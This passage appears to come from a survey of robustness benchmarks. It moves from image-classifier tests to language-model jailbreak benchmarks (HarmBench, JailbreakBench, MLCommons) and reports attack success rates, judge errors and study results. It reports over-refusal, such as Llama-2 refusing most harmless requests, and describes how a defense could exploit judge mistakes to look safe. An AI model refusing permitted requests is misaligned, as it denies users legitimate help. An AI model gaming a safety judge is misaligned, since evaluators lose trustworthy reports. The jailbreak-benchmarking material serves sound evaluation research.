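*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a leaderboard that tests defenses against many kinds of changes to images. It covers 16 defended models and nine types of attack, including ℓp changes, color shifts, elastic distortions, JPEG compression changes, and small movements of pixels. Each attack is tested at 20 strengths, giving 180 tests per model and 2,880 in total.

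A low score under a given attack may mean that the model is weak or that the attack is hard for every model. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each model with the best accuracy that they think a model could reach under that attack, which they estimate through adversarial training. Their competitiveness ratio for one attack is

100 × model's accuracy / best accuracy.

If a model has 40% accuracy under an attack where the best accuracy is 80%, its ratio is 50. If it has 60% under another attack where the best is also 60%, its ratio is 100. The leaderboard reports the average and lowest ratios over all attacks, which are 75 and 50 in this example.

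A second measure shows how abruptly robustness falls when an attack differs slightly from those in training. It is the largest ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in attack strength among attacks of similar strength. If a model trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.50 has 60% accuracy at that budget and 58% at 0.51, the ratio is 0.02/0.01, or 2. A high value would suggest that the developer had fitted the model too closely to one value of ε. RobustBench can't reveal this because it tests only one budget per track.

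Existing defenses had made progress on average, but each of the 16 models did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. This is possible because the attacker chooses how to change the input after seeing how the model behaves. The worst-case result depends heavily on which attacks the organizers include and how strong they make them, since adding an attack can never improve it. The result is good evidence that none of these models was broadly robust, but it doesn't show how far they were from a realistic level of safety.

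Dai and colleagues also found that trends in tests against a single known attack did not always hold in tests against several attacks. Larger networks and extra data raised scores on RobustBench's ℓ∞ track, but the same methods may not protect a model against changes that were absent from its training.

### Corruptions, new images and random changes

Robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't always carry over to changes that no attacker chose, such as fog. In the fog test on RobustBench's project page, all three ℓ∞-robust networks scored at least 35 points below the ordinary network. Croce and colleagues refer to an explanation based on spatial frequency. Fog mainly affects the broad, gradual variations in an image, and adversarial training seems to make networks rely more on these variations and less on fine detail.

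Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images on average, but fog is an exception. Croce and colleagues found that the average benefit tended to be largest for networks trained for ℓ2 attacks. Someone who expects a particular kind of bad weather should test for it directly, because neither robust accuracy nor average accuracy across corruptions reliably predicts how a network will perform in it.

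Croce and colleagues also tested the Model Zoo's networks on two other image sets. CIFAR-10.1 is a new sample meant to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set, and CINIC-10 includes images from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually had higher clean accuracy on these sets too. Robust accuracy on the new images, measured with AutoAttack, also rose with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

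These results suggest that progress on CIFAR-10 hasn't come only from fitting its 10,000 test images. But the original scores could be far too high for new images. If every model lost 15 points on them, the two sets of scores would still be perfectly correlated. The models with the best robust accuracy often also had better clean accuracy, which could explain part of the improvement on unmodified new images.

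Some researchers also consider worst-case tests too pessimistic for many uses, because a single harmful change outweighs billions of harmless ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, instead measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model is still right after a random change. For an image x with correct label y, it is

PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ],

where f gives the model's answer and the tester draws δ at random from a chosen distribution within the budget. If one in 1,000 such changes causes a mistake, the image has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9%, but it adds nothing to robust accuracy.

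Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets, using ordinary training, six forms of adversarial training, and several methods designed for random changes. In most cases, adversarial training produced better robustness to both adversarial and random changes than the specialized methods, with little or no extra overhead. The specialized methods gave up some adversarial robustness but kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test results.

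A developer who cares only about random changes to inputs may still benefit from the methods that RobustBench has encouraged, although the loss of clean accuracy may outweigh the gain. Probabilistic robustness still requires a threat model, because the tester has to choose the distribution of changes. A model that handles uniform noise well may do badly in fog.

### Where people and robust models disagree

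Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggested that some attacked images no longer fit their labels, even within the allowed set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines images outside that set, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain a model's answers.

They took four robust ImageNet models, two of them from RobustBench, and created images on which the models disagreed:

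1. Choose two models and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Generate pictures with BigGAN, a network trained to produce realistic images.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs until each model is confident in its own target class.
4. Show the picture to people and ask them to choose between the two classes.

The search in the third step uses only the models' outputs, so gradient masking can't disrupt it. The experiment used 1,008 images and 60 participants, with ten people judging each image.

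Each of the four models agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to test it, about the rate expected by chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no model did clearly better than chance.

The design explains part of this result. The two models always gave opposite answers and the participant had to choose one, so exactly one model agreed with the participant each time. The average for the four models therefore had to be about 50%, however well they matched people in general. One model could still have scored far above the others, and Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model with humanlike judgments would have reached about 86%. None of the four had such an advantage.

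Better evidence of a general gap comes from 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to create the images. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. However, Reznik and colleagues selected the images because robust models disagreed about them, so they are an unusually hard sample. The gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

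Among these 17 models, those with higher accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack were not significantly closer to human judgments, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship. All 21 models in the study were robust, so it also can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people than ordinary networks are. Earlier experiments cited by Reznik and colleagues found that adversarial training can have this effect. For example, when researchers altered images to change a robust network's answer, the alterations also affected what people saw.

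## Standardized robustness benchmarks for language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. In early 2024, jailbreak testing lacked a common standard, much as image classifier testing had before AutoAttack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers and proposed a common one. Two months later, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) added a public leaderboard modeled on RobustBench.

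Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench: Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag, Debenedetti and Flammarion. So did Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study of adaptive attacks. They built the leaderboard's website on RobustBench's code and cited RobustBench as an example of a unified testing platform. They standardized the requests, the models' settings and the judging, but left the choice of attack open instead of looking for an equivalent of AutoAttack, because they expected different defenses to need different attacks.

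### How the two benchmarks work

Both benchmarks start from a fixed list of "behaviors", which are harmful things that a model should not do. HarmBench has 510, of which 400 use only text and 110 include an image. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of them and must keep the other 410 for the final test, a safeguard that RobustBench lacks. A test has three steps:

1. The attack turns each behavior into one or more prompts.
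2. The model answers each prompt with up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), always choosing the most likely next token.
3. A classifier decides whether the answer shows the behavior.

For a behavior y and prompts x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c( f(xᵢ), y ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is 1 if the classifier counts it as a success and 0 if not. An answer counts even if it is a failed attempt, such as a harmful program with bugs, so a model can't look safe just because it is incompetent. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of the answers because changing it could shift the success rates in earlier tests by up to 30%.

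JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, 55 of them new. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much. Researchers who submit an attack must state whether it is white-box, black-box or transferred from another model. They also provide their prompts, which go into a public repository with the model's answers and the judge's verdicts.

| | RobustBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
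|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 images per CIFAR track | 510 behaviors | 100 harmful and 100 harmless behaviors |
| Limit on the input | Fixed norm and ε | No distance limit | No distance limit |
| Attack | AutoAttack | 18 existing methods at launch | Chosen by the submitter |
| Success | Wrong label | Verdict of a trained classifier | Verdict of a language model |
| Stored for reuse | Trained models | Behaviors, code and attack prompts | Attack prompts, answers and verdicts |

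The smaller test sets make the scores less precise. With 100 behaviors, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, more than ten times the standard error of a typical CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench.

### Why prompts have no ε

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why image research needed a limit on the attacker. The right label depends on the image, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not fooled a classifier that answers "dog". Keeping the changes within a norm ball is a rough way to ensure that the picture still shows a cat. A developer who wants a language model never to give certain kinds of answer has no such reason to limit the attacker's prompts, because those answers would be harmful whatever the prompt.

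It would also be hard to set a suitable limit on how much an attack may change a prompt. An image attack can be limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, but words have no comparable numeric scale. The number of changed words is a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

This also weakens the methods behind AutoAttack. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but replacing one token with another is not a small change. There is also no formula for harmfulness that an attack could maximize, so automated attacks optimize a substitute objective. According to Rando and colleagues, the resulting searches are extremely inefficient, and human experts often find stronger attacks than any algorithm does. Researchers studying language models mostly dropped the artificial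 limits that Gilmer and colleagues had criticized, but those limits had made the problem easier to measure.

### Judges that make mistakes

A tester can score an image classifier by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, and both benchmarks use another model to make that decision. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples. Three experts labeled the 200 jailbreak answers, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote was treated as the correct label.

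| Judge | Agreement with experts | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama-3-70B partly because its weights are public and its owner can't change it without notice. *JailMeter* (2026) later tested judging methods on another set of labeled answers. A method from HarmBench judged 79.7% of these answers correctly, but only 52.7% of those it counted as successful jailbreaks really were.

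Running more attacks on an image classifier can only bring its score closer to the truth, but when a fallible judge scores a language model's answers, each extra attack also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model answers ten attempts safely and the judge has an 11.6% chance of wrongly flagging each answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.884¹⁰, or about 71%. Real errors probably aren't independent, but simply combining attacks as AutoAttack does could still make a model look weaker than it is.

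Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much an attack's measured success can depend on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model following detailed instructions. It ranked first under the first two methods and last under the third. They read one model's 50 answers to this attack and found that 31 only restated the request. The study was small and had no human labels for checking the judges' overall accuracy, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 93 points over 150 cases.

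The number of attempts also matters, as it does for randomized image classifiers. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five candidate answers. They also changed how one of the attacks searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

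HarmBench and JailbreakBench both make the model answer deterministically, much as RobustBench admits only deterministic classifiers. This makes results easier to reproduce, but chatbots often choose their words partly at random. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, failed on none of their 50 requests. They also sent it each request 100 times with no jailbreak, using the default randomness of a common program for running such models, and the language model judge counted half of the requests as failures. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since the answers included incoherent and unrelated text, but the result suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

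A developer can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense with an output filter similar to the judge could get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. JailbreakBench therefore bans submissions that use its judge, and its organizers may check entries by hand.

### No attack works on every model

HarmBench's first large comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. JailbreakBench's initial results, in percent, show the same pattern.

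| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt with RS | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

Llama 2 would have seemed almost impossible to jailbreak if tested with only the first three attacks. HarmBench had also reported its lowest average attack success rates among open models for two versions of Llama 2. But the fourth attack, which three of JailbreakBench's authors had developed and partly tuned by hand, succeeded on 90% of behaviors. By contrast, new attacks rarely change the scores of ordinary adversarially trained image classifiers by much.

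Results for the same attack can also differ between benchmarks. GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in HarmBench and 3% of the time in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues thought their GCG rates were lower than earlier ones mainly because they had chosen harder behaviors and a more cautious judge.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried adversarial training, teaching a model to refuse a pool of GCG prompts that they repeatedly updated during training. GCG's success rate on the new model was 5.9%, the lowest of any model they tested, but the training helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG. Within six model families, spanning 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, although larger networks had done better on CIFAR-10.

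JailbreakBench's first tests of defenses reused prompts that attackers had made for the undefended models. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that this gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later reported that defenses with good scores on fixed test sets did badly against adaptive attacks.

### Has the problem become harder?

Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems researchers had already failed to solve. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Besides the difficulties with prompts, judges and attacks, they note that companies update their models without announcing it, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

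Usefulness is also harder to measure than clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless. In JailbreakBench's tests, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so Llama-2's resistance to three of the four attacks may partly reflect a tendency to refuse. The organizers flag a model only if it refuses more than 90% of these requests, a very lenient limit.

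There are several objections to this pessimism. One is that researchers may have moved from toy problems to the ones that matter. Another is that preventing a harmful answer in every context could be easier than labeling every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful information can take many forms, which makes it difficult to define or test whether a model never reveals it. A third objection is that newer models are harder to jailbreak. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but say that it mostly reflects progress against average attacks, while most models still fail against the strongest ones.

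The evidence on judges and attacks supports their claim about measurement, but it doesn't establish that there has been no progress, because tests too unreliable to confirm an improvement can't rule one out either. For scientific work, they recommend smaller, precisely defined problems, like ℓp robustness for images. One of their examples limits the attacker to adding a prefix of fixed length. A standard attack might be more useful there, but the results would be less informative about attackers who don't keep to the limit.

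### Open and secret test sets

JailbreakBench's leaderboard has become dated. In January 2026 it was still online, and its developers still labelled it version 0 and invited submissions. The instructions specified attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2, both models from 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench* record, which runs to about August 2025, lists the last code change around the middle of that year and the last software release in about 2024.

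Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, reject JailbreakBench's policy of publishing everything. They argue that developers can train models on public prompts and tune them to a public judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, therefore shows its attacks, altered prompts and judge settings only to authorized reviewers. Secrecy makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but also prevents most outsiders from finding mistakes. RobustBench relied on such outside checks to correct some of its scores.

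The benchmark, published in October 2026, tested eight open models on 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. Each model received the original requests and versions altered by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, averaged over the models and the 11 attacks in the analysis. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

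Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. The models may have detected the attacks or misinterpreted the altered requests, or the judge may have misclassified their answers. A real attacker could always send the original request, so a worst-case score that included the original request could never improve under attack. Maple and colleagues instead averaged over attacks, as DEEPSEC had done for images. Their figures measure how models respond to typical known attacks, which is a much easier test than facing an attacker who can choose the most effective one.

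The judge also casts doubt on the main results, because its error rate on them is unknown. On 859 answers labeled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers, and one person labeled the rest. At these error rates, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers in the whole benchmark, no matter how many were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the labeled sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole.

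Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the judge's error but not error that differs between models. They are withholding each model's results for individual categories of harm until they can publish them with margins of error.
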